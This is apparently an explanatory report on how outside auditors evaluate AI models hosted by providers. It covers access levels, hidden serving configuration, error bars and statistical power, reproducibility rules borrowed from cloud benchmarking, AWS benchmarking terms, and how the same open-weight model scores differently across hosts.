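# Auditing AI models hosted by someone else: access terms, disclosure and uncertainty margins

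## Hosted models and what an outside auditor does not control

Auditing an AI model means systematically evaluating it against criteria the auditor set in advance. An auditor might test whether a model rates male and female job applicants alike, or count how many questions on a chemistry exam it answers correctly. Many of the most widely used models are hosted, meaning that an organisation keeps the model on its own computers and sells answers through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. An outside auditor sends questions to a hosted model much as a customer would and bases the audit on the answers.

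A model's developer trains it, and a provider runs it and sells access to it. The provider may be the developer or another company, such as a cloud firm. An endpoint is one provider's running service for one model, and the caller selects the model by writing its identifier, a short name such as "claude-fable-5", into the request. An outside auditor is therefore measuring something that another party owns, hosts and can change.

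### The path of one request

Suppose an auditor wants to ask a model 400 exam questions. The auditor's harness (the software that builds and sends the prompts, retries failures and collects the answers) submits each question with the model's identifier and a few settings. One setting is the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words.

The provider's routing software picks a server for each request. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs them on three kinds of hardware and aims for equal quality on all three. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail how that can fail. From 5 August 2025, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs, which gave some users worse answers. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst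 hour of 31 August, but the model identifier stayed the same throughout.

Filters may then stop the request. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes safety classifiers, programs that screen requests for dangerous content, on Fable 5 and none on Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's developer page *Refusals and fallback*, a declined request produces a normal response with a field that marks it as a refusal. Harmless security work can also trigger the filter. If the caller has switched on fallback, another Claude model answers instead, and the response carries that model's name. Later turns in the conversation can then go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Inspect, the evaluation software of UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute), has an option for this fallback, so an auditor can easily end up with scores from two models, and a harness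 that stores only the text will record them all under one model's name.

These signals help only where the provider sends them. Tech Jack Solutions, a website that relays press reports, writes that Fable 5's classifier at first weakened the model's answers to some flagged requests without notice, and that Anthropic replaced this with visible fallback on 11 June 2026, two days after launch. If this is accurate, an auditor who tested in those two days could not have told from the logs which answers had been weakened.

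A request that passes the filters reaches the model together with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions placed before the user's text. A caller using a bare API usually writes the system prompt, but in a finished product the provider writes it and may keep it private. The model then computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a sampling step draws one. Anthropic's servers draw only from the most likely tokens, those whose probabilities together reach a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. These two steps repeat until the answer is complete or a filter cuts it off.

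Faults in sampling are hard to spot from outside. One of the August 2025 bugs could exclude the most likely token from sampling, and the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten governmental members, points out that the way a provider batches requests can alone change the output, even at a temperature of zero.

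| Stage | What the auditor sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The question, identifier and settings sent | Nothing |
| Routing | At most indirect signs, such as delay | Server, hardware, software version |
| Filters | Refusal and fallback notices, if the provider sends them | Thresholds, unannounced interventions |
| System prompt | The auditor's own text | Anything the provider adds |
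| Model | The model name in the response | Weights, internal activity, numerical precision |
| Sampling | The settings requested; at some endpoints, token probabilities | The sampling code, batching |
| Returned text | The answer, token counts, reason for stopping | Text that a filter held back |

### Four things in other hands

The weights, the numbers a model learns in training, stay with the developer or provider. The auditor cannot inspect them or keep a copy of the model to retest if somebody disputes the result.

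The serving configuration is everything between the weights and the answer: numerical precision, sampling settings, system prompt, filters, routing and hardware. It varies enough between providers that the same model can perform differently from one endpoint to another. The section on open-weight models covers the causes.

The filters, system prompt and fallback rules around the model need separate treatment from the rest of the configuration, because they change what the model receives or what the caller gets back rather than how the arithmetic runs. An auditor who knows the system prompt can sometimes tell whether the model was unable to answer or was instructed not to.

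The provider also decides when a hosted model changes. Version drift is a change in how a model is served while its identifier still refers to the same model, as happened in August 2025. Product drift is the replacement, redirection or retirement of the model behind an identifier. Providers may disclose changes late. Anthropic published its account of the three bugs on 17 September, more than three weeks after the 25 August deployments that introduced two of them.

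Some developers release their weights for download. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) gives Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek as examples of at least partial release. An auditor with such a model can store the exact file, fix the precision and the sampling code, leave out the filters and repeat the test a year later, but is also responsible for any mistakes in the setup. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers degraded serving a particular risk for evaluators who run models themselves, for example because they compress the weights too much or format the conversation template wrongly. It recommends a trial run to compare against published scores. Even a flawless run describes the weights as the auditor ran them, which may not be what any paying customer receives.

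### Three depths of access

Black-box access lets the auditor send inputs and observe outputs. It gives no view of the calculations that led from one to the other.

Grey-box access also gives the auditor some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigned to each token, but the auditor still cannot examine or change the weights at will.

White-box access lets the auditor see and work with the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. The auditor can then trace or alter the computation. If the weights must stay with the developer, the auditor can do this on the developer's premises or through a controlled interface.

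Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to being able to both crash-test the car and inspect every part. They consider black-box access the minimum for a meaningful audit. Whether it is enough is disputed, and that dispute concerns evaluations arranged with developers.

Papers define access labels such as "grey-box" differently, so an audit report that gives only the label leaves it unclear what access the auditor had. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning (further training on the evaluator's own data) as grey-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts fine-tuning in a separate class called "outside-the-box", along with logs and documentation. In *AI Forensics Across White-,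 Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), "grey-box" means access to server logs and system prompts but not to model internals.

Depth of access is also separate from whether the filters are on. Charnock and colleagues list under black-box access both a model without refusal training and the ability to switch off safety classifiers. An evaluator with those privileges can learn more about dangerous capabilities than a customer of the public endpoint can, though both see only text.

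### Three objects of an audit

"The model scored 70%" can refer to three different things. The first is the named model, which is the set of weights that the identifier denotes, tested under stated settings. The second is the service as delivered, which is whatever a customer of that endpoint gets, including refusals and fallback answers. The third is the strongest capability, which is the best performance anyone could get from the model with enough elicitation (better prompts, more attempts, tools, further training).

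The score depends on whether the audit measures the service as delivered, the named model or that model's strongest capability. In an invented case, an auditor sends 400 questions on computer security. A filter declines 40 of them, and the model answers the other 360 and gets 280 right. Without fallback, the service scores 280 out of 400, or 70%. With fallback, another model takes the 40 declined questions and gets 24 right, which raises the service's score to 76%, a combined result for the two models. The audit doesn't show how the named model would have answered the declined questions. It might have got none or all of them right, so its score on the full set lies anywhere from 70% to 80%. Its strongest capability could be higher still, since a better prompt might correct some of the 80 wrong answers.

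These figures are all correct, but they serve different purposes. A hospital choosing a product needs the score of the service. A government worried about cyberattacks needs to know the model's strongest capability, which deployed filters can hide, as Charnock and colleagues observe. The access an auditor needs depends on which figure they want to measure. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a chapter of a US government report, suggests that access to inputs and outputs may be enough to examine an application for unlawful discrimination, and relays comments that examining malicious use of advanced models requires much more access.

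### The ordinary error bar

Suppose the auditor has settled on the service and has its score, 280 right out of 400. Another 400 questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different figure. The usual measure of that wobble is the standard error, for which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for answers that are simply right or wrong:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

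Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. With p = 0.70 and n = 400, p(1 − p) is 0.21. Dividing by 400 gives 0.000525, and the square root of that is the standard error, 0.0229, or 2.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, here about 4.5 points, so the auditor reports 70% ± 4.5 points, or 65.5% to 74.5%. If the auditor repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true value. The standard error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving the interval takes four times as many questions, and an interval of ± 1 point would take about 8,000.

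Studies often report results without any measure of variability. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), a review of studies on hiring, found that 21 of 28 did so.

Miller separates the chance variation that the interval covers into variation from the choice of test questions and variation from sampling an answer to each one. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, answer sampling accounts for two thirds of the total variance. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces that part. Token probabilities remove it altogether when the answer is a single token, so grey-box access can narrow an error bar without adding questions.

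The formula also assumes that the questions are independent and represent a wider population of similar ones. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on that population from accuracy on the fixed list of questions. The simple interval is valid for the wider population but too wide for the fixed list, where the choice of questions adds no random variation.

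### What more questions cannot repair

Random error pushes some measurements up and others down, and averages out to zero. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, contrasts it with systematic error, which introduces a consistent bias. If a kitchen scale reads 20 grams heavy at every weighing, the average of a thousand weighings will still be about 20 grams too high.

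The error bar measures only random error. It does not widen if the provider changed the model the day after the test, if another model answered some requests, or if a poor prompt kept the score below what the model could do. In the worst hour of the August 2025 routing fault, 16% of requests were misrouted. If accuracy was, hypothetically, 50% on misrouted requests and 70% on the others, the expected score would have fallen by 3.2 points in that hour. That is less than the 4.5 points of the error bar, so a single run of 400 questions could easily have looked normal. Anthropic says its own evaluations did not capture the degradation users were reporting.

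What counts as systematic error depends on what the audit is measuring. If a filter declines 40 questions, a measurement of the model's strongest capability will be too low, but a measurement of the service will not, because the refusals are part of what the customer gets. An auditor who has not specified which of the two is being tested cannot say in which direction the result is off, or by how much. The section on margins gives the full error budget.

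Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. Suppose a model's true accuracy falls from 70% to 65% between two audits, each with 400 fresh questions. The standard error of the difference is about 3.3 points, and a test at the usual 5% significance level would detect the fall only about 33% of the time. It would detect a fall to 60% about 85% of the time. To detect the 5-point fall 80% of the time, the auditor would need nearly 1,400 questions in each audit, though using the same questions both times usually reduces that number.

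Low statistical power matters most when an audit finds nothing. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, which starts from a presumption (say, that the service has not changed) and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. Under that presumption, a small, noisy audit favours the provider because it will usually find no change, whether or not one took place. Small samples and noisy measures can also suggest a change where there was none, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of both errors. The remedy is to ask more questions, but the provider partly controls how many an auditor can ask. Charnock and colleagues note that rate limits on a public endpoint may keep an evaluator from reaching a statistically significant result.

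## Reporting rules from public-cloud benchmarking and which of them carry over

Researchers who time software on rented computers have long worked with hardware they cannot see and somebody else can change. A public cloud, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Google Cloud, rents out virtual machines, each of which uses part of a larger computer but behaves like a separate one. The customer picks a machine type by name, much as an API caller picks a model by its identifier. The provider decides which physical computer to use, who else shares it and how much network capacity each customer gets. A benchmark in this field is a standard program the researcher runs and times. The same program on the same machine type can run much slower on one day than on another.

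### Too few runs

Uta, Custura and colleagues (2019), in *Is Big Data Performance Reproducible in Modern Cloud Networks?*, checked how published research had dealt with this. They ran a keyword search on all 1,867 articles that four leading computer-systems conferences published between 2008 and 2018. From the 138 matches, they selected by hand the 44 that reported experiments on a public cloud. Those 44 articles had more than 11,000 citations.

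In over 60% of the articles, the researchers left out basic facts, such as how often they had repeated an experiment or whether a number was an average or a median. Among the articles that did report averages or medians, only 37% gave any variance or confidence interval. Most researchers who stated their number of repetitions had used 3, 5 or 10.

Uta and colleagues tested whether so few runs could mislead by imitating eight real clouds on a private cluster of 16 machines. For each cloud, they varied the cluster's network speed at random within the range that an earlier study had recorded. They then timed K-Means, a standard program that sorts data into groups, on each imitation cloud and used the median of 50 runs and its 95% confidence interval as the reference. The median of 3 runs fell outside that interval on six of the eight clouds, and the median of 10 runs fell outside it on three.

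Ordinary random noise would produce about the same result. If run times follow a bell curve and the runs are independent, a 3-run median falls outside the 50-run interval about 60% of the time and a 10-run median about 35% of the time, or roughly five and three clouds out of eight. A median can also fall outside the interval without being badly wrong, because 50 runs give a narrow interval. So the experiment mostly shows that 3 runs reveal little about a variable system, whether or not it is a cloud.

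More runs solve this problem, though it may take many. On Google Cloud and a small private research cloud, where the variation did look random, the team needed at least 70 runs for some benchmarks to bring the 95% interval within 1% of the median.

### When one run changes the next

Some variation is systematic. From October 2018 to February 2019, Uta and colleagues sent data almost continuously between pairs of rented machines at Amazon, Google and the research cloud. Speeds varied on all eleven machine types they tried. They ranged from 13 to 15.8 gigabits per second on one Google type and from 1 to 10 on one Amazon type, where the team traced the variation to a hidden quota.

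The quota is an allowance of the kind engineers call a token bucket. A fresh Amazon c5.xlarge machine could send about 10 gigabits per second. After roughly ten minutes at full speed, it had used up the allowance and its speed fell to about 1 gigabit per second. The allowance refilled completely only after the network had been idle for several minutes. Customers could not see how much was left, and two machines of the same type did not always start with the same amount.

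Under such a quota, each run leaves less of the allowance for the next. Uta and colleagues copied Amazon's scheme on their own cluster and found that the starting allowance alone could change the performance of network-heavy programs by 25% to 50%. They then ran a standard set of database queries with smaller and smaller starting allowances, to imitate a researcher running experiments back to back. For one query that hardly depended on the network, the confidence interval narrowed with more runs, as standard statistics predicts. For another that depended on it heavily, the interval widened, and the early estimates of the median turned out to be wrong. About 80% of the queries behaved like the second one, and most of the estimated medians were more than 10% off by the time the allowance had run out.

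This makes the ordinary error bar unreliable because its formula assumes independent observations. If the measurements depend on one another, repeating them 400 times may give a researcher much less information than the formula implies, or the earlier runs may have slowed down the machine that the later runs measure.

Hosted AI models have hidden state too. For instance, under Anthropic's fallback rule, one refusal can change which model gives the later answers in the same conversation. An auditor can prevent this by asking each question in a new conversation. But the auditor cannot empty the provider's queues, and heavy testing may trigger a rate limit or move requests to busier servers.

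Renting the same machine type did not guarantee the same network speed. Until August 2019, every c5.xlarge machine that Uta and colleagues rented could send 10 gigabits per second. From that month, some of the new ones could send only 5. The team could not tell whether Amazon was responding to a busy month or had changed its policy permanently. The change is equivalent to what this report calls version drift in models.

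### The rules that followed

Uta and colleagues recommend using a fresh set of machines for every experiment or, where that costs too much, leaving the machines idle between runs. They also suggest running experiments in random order and at different times of day and year. Before each new experiment, they advise measuring basics such as network speed and delay, and publishing these readings, which they call performance fingerprints, with the results. If the readings have changed when somebody repeats the work, the two sets of results are not comparable.

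Papadopoulos, Versluis and colleagues (2021), in *Methodological Principles for Reproducible Performance Evaluation in Cloud Computing*, set out eight principles, which they regard as a minimum:

- Repeat each experiment enough times, and quantify the confidence in the result.
- Test a range of workloads and configurations, if possible chosen at random from realistic ones.
- Describe the hardware, the software, the settings and the aim of each experiment.
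- Release at least a representative part of the software and data.
- Report how the results are spread out as well as their average.
- Back any conclusion with a statistical test.
- Give the unit of every quantity.
- Report the pricing model, the resources used and the amount charged.

They also reviewed papers published from 2012 to 2017 in 16 leading journals and conferences, and found that few followed all the rules. Researchers broke the rule on statistical tests most often. Some drew error bars without defining them, so a reader could not tell whether a bar stood for a standard error, a full range or something else. Others described their set-up with little more than the marketing name of a machine type, which the August 2019 episode shows is not enough.

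Papadopoulos and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reproducibility. Technical reproducibility means that a reader has all the information needed to repeat the experiment. Claim reproducibility means that a new experiment supports the same conclusion, even if the numbers differ. They consider it rarely possible, and usually unnecessary, to reproduce the exact numbers in a cloud.

Commercial benchmarks often leave the experimenter less choice. SPEC, an industry body that publishes standard performance tests, requires five runs in the baseline experiment of its 2018 cloud benchmark. Its 2017 processor benchmark allows two or three runs, and the tester must report the worse of two or the median of three. For one of its server tests, SPEC rejects results that vary too much from run to run. Five runs won't give a narrow interval on a noisy system, but fixing the number stops a tester from continuing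 until a good result turns up. An auditor can get the same protection by fixing the number of questions and repetitions in advance.

Practice was still patchy some years later. In *Sampling in Cloud Benchmarking*, Akbari and Hauswirth (2025) randomly sampled 100 papers published from 2019 to 2023 and kept the 68 with experiments in a cloud, which contained 115 studies. In 56 of these studies, they could not tell how many times the researchers had run each benchmark. The other 59 had a median of 25 runs, and about one in seven had only one. Of the studies that stated how many benchmarks they used, just over half used only one.

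Akbari and Hauswirth also looked at when researchers ran their tests, which earlier advice had mostly treated as a detail. Researchers can choose test times at random because they can list all the hours of a week, but they can't list every benchmark they might have used. Only 28 of the 115 studies used a probability-based method to choose times, such as a run every four hours. In 57 studies, the researchers ran the tests whenever it was convenient. Testing only at night, when fewer customers are using the machines, may make a service look faster than it is for most customers.

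Only 17 of the 115 studies published their measured data in full. Akbari and Hauswirth ask researchers to explain their choice of benchmarks and times, describe the procedure in enough detail for others to repeat it, acknowledge possible bias, and put code and raw data in a permanent archive. They stress that repeating a biased benchmark does not reduce its bias, because the error is systematic, like that of the kitchen scale.

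### Who may publish a benchmark

A researcher may follow all these rules and still have no right to publish. Some software licences contain a DeWitt clause, which forbids customers, including auditors who accept the licence, to publish benchmark results. It is named after David DeWitt, a database researcher. By the usual account, Oracle introduced the first such clause in the 1980s after one of his benchmarks showed its database performing badly.

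Section 1.8 of the Service Terms that AWS (2026) posted on 11 May lets customers run "benchmarks or comparative tests or evaluations" of AWS services and publish the results on two conditions. The customer must include in any publication, and send to AWS, "all information necessary to replicate" the benchmark. The customer must also agree that AWS may benchmark the customer's own products and publish the results, even if the customer's licence forbids it. The same wording was in force in August 2025 (AWS, 2025), and Sinnet applies it in the terms for AWS's Beijing region.

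Small Datum's *Copyleft vs the DeWitt Clause* (2020), a blog post, compares this to copyleft, a type of software licence that requires anyone who passes on a program to pass on the same freedoms with it. The blogger, who is not a lawyer, suggests that a competitor that publishes a benchmark of AWS may lose the protection of its own DeWitt clause. A university or non-profit auditor with no product to benchmark gives up little, but an AI developer testing a rival's service might give up a good deal.

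Read literally, section 1.8 of the AWS terms obliges anyone who performs a benchmark to send AWS the replication details, even if they never publish the results. Products that AWS labels as previews fall under different rules. AWS owns all observations about how a preview performs and treats them as confidential, and the customer may use them only for internal evaluation. An auditor who tests a preview therefore cannot rely on section 1.8 for permission to publish.

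It is less clear whether section 1.8 covers the AI models on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for models from many developers. Section 1.8 mentions only "the Services", while the Service Terms class all third-party models on Bedrock as "Third-Party Content", which the AWS Customer Agreement deals with in a separate clause. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* names the seller of each model. AWS itself sells the Qwen models, which Alibaba trained, while Anthropic sells the Claude models under its own terms.

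Timing Bedrock's responses is clearly benchmarking an AWS service, but grading Claude's answers through Bedrock may be benchmarking an AWS service, Anthropic's product or both. Claude Platform on AWS is a separate offering in which Anthropic processes requests outside AWS and Anthropic's terms govern use. Until AWS clarifies whether grading a model's answers counts as benchmarking its service, a cautious auditor would meet the conditions of section 1.8 and also check the terms of whoever sells the model.

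AWS's terms also allow it to tell the company behind a third-party model about a customer's use of the model, though not the content of the customer's requests, so an auditor may not be able to test the model unannounced.

### Which rules carry over to hosted models

The two fields differ mainly in what they measure. A cloud benchmark measures how fast and how cheaply a researcher's own program runs on the researcher's own data, and a slow network delays the output without changing it. An AI audit measures how somebody else's model behaves, so a hidden change in the service can change the answer. The benchmark researcher can also move a program such as K-Means to another cloud or keep a copy for ten years, which an auditor cannot do with a closed model.

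Publishing the code and data of a K-Means benchmark does not stop the next researcher from using it. But if published exam questions get into a model's training data, the model may remember the answers, and the exam would then no longer measure its ability.

| Rule from cloud benchmarking | What it becomes for a hosted AI model | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the measurement | Ask enough questions, ask each more than once, and open a new conversation each time | Yes |
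| Spread runs over time | Choose times at random and log the time of every request | Yes, but a long audit may straddle a version change |
| Cover several workloads | Vary the topic, wording and format of the prompts | Yes |
| Describe the set-up | Name the provider, endpoint, identifier, date, settings and harness, and list what is unknown | Needs altering, since the auditor cannot name the hardware |
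| Check a baseline first | Ask a small fixed set of questions at the start of each session | Needs altering |
| State the statistics | Give the number of questions, the spread, the interval and how refusals count | Yes |
| Report the cost | Give the number of tokens and the price paid | Yes |
| Release raw data | Publish the outputs, but hold back test questions that others will need | Conflicts in part |
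| Disclose enough to replicate | Publish the method and code, and keep full logs in case the model disappears | Conflicts in part, and the version may be gone |

In a cloud benchmark, the researcher usually runs one program many times. But an auditor has to choose the number of questions and the number of attempts at each one separately, because asking the same 400 questions ten times shows very little about how the model would handle others.

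Spreading an audit over several days can make its result more precise without adding questions. Suppose, for illustration, that a service's true accuracy varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 2 points, because of routing or load. The 400-question audit with 70% correct answers had a standard error of 2.3 points. If the auditor asks all 400 questions on one day and wants the result to describe the service in general, the daily variation raises the standard error to √(2.3² + 2²), or about 3.0 points. Asking 40 questions on each of ten days reduces it to √(2.3² + 2²/10), or about 2.4 points. The usual formula gives 2.3 points either way, so an auditor who relied on it after a one-day audit would be overconfident.

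Spreading requests over a longer period increases the risk that the provider updates the model partway through the audit. Sending them in random order limits the effect on the comparison. For example, an auditor testing whether a model favours male job applicants might send all the male CVs on Monday and all the female ones on Tuesday. If the provider changed something on Monday night, the change would look like bias. If the auditor mixes the CVs at random, any change affects both groups about equally, although the result then describes a blend of two versions. Logging the time of every request lets the auditor split the data by time later and check whether the model's behaviour changed.

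The rule on set-up changes the most. A cloud researcher can name a machine type and a region, but an auditor of a hosted model often doesn't know either, or the numerical precision or software version. AWS, for example, may compute the answers for its own Bedrock-powered products in whichever region suits it best. Papadopoulos and colleagues noticed that cloud researchers seldom discuss how unknown details might affect their results. That discussion ought to be compulsory in an AI audit because so much of the set-up is unknown. If the precision was unknown, for instance, the auditor should say so and estimate how much it could have changed the score.

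Uta and colleagues' fingerprints don't transfer directly either. Anyone can measure a network's speed in seconds, but there is no comparable measure of a model's behaviour. The nearest substitute is a fixed set of questions asked before every session. With 50 questions and accuracy around 70%, the standard error is about 6.5 points, so the check would detect a breakdown but miss a drift of a few points. The tests for substitution, covered in their own section, are better at catching small changes. Auditors can't rely on the provider to announce these changes. AWS, for example, promises reasonable efforts to give notice of scheduled maintenance, and exempts emergencies.

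The statistical rules carry over without changes. The rule about units matters because "accuracy" can refer to different percentages. In the invented audit where the model answered 360 of 400 questions and got 280 right, its accuracy is 70% of the questions asked but 78% of the questions answered. Averages also hide rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 requests, an audit of 400 requests has a 67% chance of finding none. Cloud researchers had a similar problem with the slowest runs, which Uta and colleagues found harder to estimate than the median.

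The interests of science and auditing conflict over the release of raw data. Readers need the questions to judge whether a test was fair. But once the questions are public, any developer can train on them, by accident or on purpose, so the next audit needs new ones. Some outputs are also unsafe to publish, such as working instructions for an attack. Papadopoulos and colleagues ask only for a representative subset and accept reduced releases for reasons of privacy or intellectual property. An auditor could publish 40 of the 400 questions, chosen at random, with the scores on all 400 and the rules for writing more questions. A trusted third party could hold the rest and check the scoring.

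Audits need good records even more than cloud benchmarks do. Once a provider retires a model, an audit of it is no longer technically reproducible, however completely the auditor described it. A later auditor can put the same questions to the successor, but a different result would not show that the original finding was wrong. The stored answers are the only evidence left of how the old model behaved, so the auditor should keep every prompt and every response, with its timestamp and reported model name, even if most of this stays private for years. Anthropic's terms for Claude on Bedrock should make this easier, since they give the customer ownership of the outputs.

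The same conflict makes section 1.8 of the AWS terms awkward for an audit with secret questions. "All information necessary to replicate" could well include the questions themselves, and AWS wants that information both published and given to AWS. AWS develops its own AI models, including the Nova family, and section 1.8 doesn't limit what it may do with the information it receives. By contrast, Anthropic's Bedrock terms bar Anthropic from training on what customers send through the service, so asking Claude the questions there should not put them in Anthropic's training data. An auditor could argue that the method, the code and a random sample of questions are enough for someone else to replicate the benchmark with new questions. Whether AWS would accept that is uncertain, so it would be sensible to get its written agreement before sending the first request.

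## One open-weight model sold by many providers

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with enough hardware can run the model and sell access to it. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a dozen smaller hosts all sell access to gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. An auditor can send the same questions to each provider. The weights are supposed to be identical, so any difference beyond chance should come from how each provider serves them. Auditors of closed models can rarely isolate the effect of serving this clearly.

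### What the AI Ping study measured

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied this market from October to December 2025. Their data came from AI Ping, a Chinese service that measures providers and forwards customers' requests to them. It listed 29 providers, of which 23 sold DeepSeek-V3.1. The study defines what a customer buys as a "service object" with eight parts:

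S = (v, p, π, W, C, L, R, t)

Here v is the exact variant of the model, p the provider and π the protocol (the format of requests and answers). W is the context limit, the most text the model can handle at once. C is the price, L the speed, R the reliability and t the time of measurement. A customer who changes any of the eight may get a different service under the same model name.

Prices varied least, with most providers of popular models charging within 5% of the developer's own price. Speed, context limits and error messages varied much more. Li and colleagues treat the context limit as a threshold. An endpoint that accepts 64,000 tokens cannot do a task that needs 100,000, however fast or cheap it is.

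Some providers handled over a million requests and responded slowly to fewer than 0.3% of them, while others handled fewer requests and responded slowly to nearly 5%. The rate also depended on the model, so Li and colleagues recommend judging each provider-model pair separately.

The error messages matter most to an auditor. Every web response carries a status code, a three-digit number that should tell the caller's software whether the request worked. Li and colleagues found that it often didn't:

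| Status code | Normal meaning | What came back | Risk for an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Success | Nothing | The harness marks an empty answer as wrong |
| 200 | Success | An error message | The harness grades the error message as an answer |
| 400 | The caller made a mistake | A report of a fault at the provider | The harness gives up on a request that might have worked |
| 500 | The server failed | "Unknown error" | The auditor cannot tell what went wrong |
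| 503 | Service unavailable | Nothing | The auditor cannot tell what went wrong |

They describe both 200 errors and the 500 error as very frequent but publish no counts.

The study did not test whether any answer was correct or whether providers were running the weights they advertised. It calculated that AI Ping's choice of providers for about 1.5 million Qwen3-32B requests cut the cost from 7,355 to 4,577 yuan, but did not check whether the cheaper answers were as good. The request logs are private and the threshold for a "slow" response is unpublished, so outsiders cannot recompute the rates. Several authors disclose that they work for QingCheng.AI, the company behind AI Ping, which benefits if customers believe that choosing between providers is worthwhile. An outsider could check the odd error messages and the context limits by sending a few requests, so these findings are easier to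 trust than the percentages.

### How far the answers differ

The broadest comparison of answer quality is the Endpoint Accuracy Index, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) launched on 4 August. The company runs the official weights on its own machines, following the developer's instructions, to get a reference result. It then scores each provider's endpoint as a percentage of that reference.

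Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* describes three equally weighted tests. The first has 500 tool-calling tasks, in which the model must ask for an outside program in an exact format. The second has 250 hard academic questions, and the third has 25 questions about sets of documents totalling around 100,000 tokens. The company runs the first test three times and the others ten times.

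In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed 15 hosts of OpenAI's model. Ten scored between 97% and 104% of the reference, three between 90% and 93%, Together AI 81% and Google Vertex 78%. Price predicted accuracy poorly. CoreWeave, the cheapest host per task, matched the reference, while Cerebras, the most expensive, reached 92%.

GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had a similar spread. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis had scores for 11 of the model's 18 hosts, ranging from 73% to 100%. DeepSeek V4 Pro varied less. When the index launched, most of the hosts serving DeepSeek V4 Pro were statistically indistinguishable from the reference.

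A host's score as a percentage of the reference's score differs from its percentage of correct answers. On the tool-calling test, the gpt-oss-120b reference got 37% right and some hosts got 22%, which is 15 percentage points lower, or 59% of the reference's score.

The gaps on everyday questions are probably smaller, because Artificial Analysis chose hard questions on which hosts' scores tend to differ. But two of its rules favour the hosts. If it has several runs from the same date, it uses the one with the fewest failed tasks, and a host can ask for a retest, which replaces the old score.

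The index's error bars also account for less uncertainty than an auditor might assume. They reflect the variation between repeats of the same questions but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions, which matters for a test with only 25. With 15 hosts, a few small gaps may also be due to chance. If every host matched the reference exactly and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 54% chance that at least one 95% interval missed the reference.

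Scores also go out of date. In August 2025, soon after the release of gpt-oss-120b, Artificial Analysis ran the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, 32 times on each host. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, singled out the AIME as the test with the widest spread. According to Durner, in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, Amazon Bedrock was 10% behind the leading host on that test and 6.3 points behind on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. Durner adds that later reports gave higher accuracies. By November 2026, Bedrock had the highest score of the 15 hosts, although on different tests, so a warning about Bedrock that was reasonable in the first month would have been misleading by then.

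Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, checks companies that sell its open-weight models. Its tool sends a fixed set of prompts to a provider and compares the resulting tool calls with those from Moonshot's own API (EvalScope, *K2-Vendor-Verifier*). In a test of Kimi K2 Thinking from 15 November 2025, Moonshot's standard endpoint made 1,958 tool calls and its Turbo endpoint made 1,984 (Moonshot AI, *K2 Vendor Verifier*). The provider Fireworks made 1,703, all in the correct format but about 13% fewer than the standard endpoint.

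The difference between Fireworks and Moonshot is about ten times the difference between Moonshot's own two endpoints, so it is unlikely to be noise. But these are counts of tool calls, which can include calls the model didn't need to make. Fireworks' version may have been worse at the tasks or just less likely to call tools. Moonshot also competes with the providers it checks and uses its own API as the standard.

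An apparent gap between two endpoints is sometimes no larger than the variation between runs at one of them. *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2* (Singh and Vempati, 2026) tested models on 28 tasks with particle-physics software. It ran Llama 3.3 70B on a local workstation and through GitHub Models, a hosting service. The hosted model passed 16 tasks and the local one 14, a gap of 7 percentage points. But in five more local runs, the model passed between 13 and 16. The hosted model got slightly more partial credit than any of those five runs, so there may be a small real difference, which a single run at each endpoint could not have confirmed or ruled out.

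### Why the same weights give different answers

The causes are easiest to follow in the order in which a request meets them.

**Settings.** If a caller doesn't specify a temperature, the provider's default applies, and defaults differ between providers. After Moonshot AI released K2 Thinking, users reported odd benchmark scores to the company. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of these to wrong sampling settings. In response, the company fixed the temperature at 1.0 on its own API in thinking mode and limited sampling to the tokens that make up the top 95% of probability. Its verifier now checks that a provider enforces the right settings before running any other test.

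Stating every setting in the request helps, but providers may interpret the same setting differently. For example, callers can often choose how much effort a reasoning model spends on the intermediate steps it writes before answering. Artificial Analysis found that some gpt-oss-120b hosts produced far fewer reasoning tokens than others at the same effort level.

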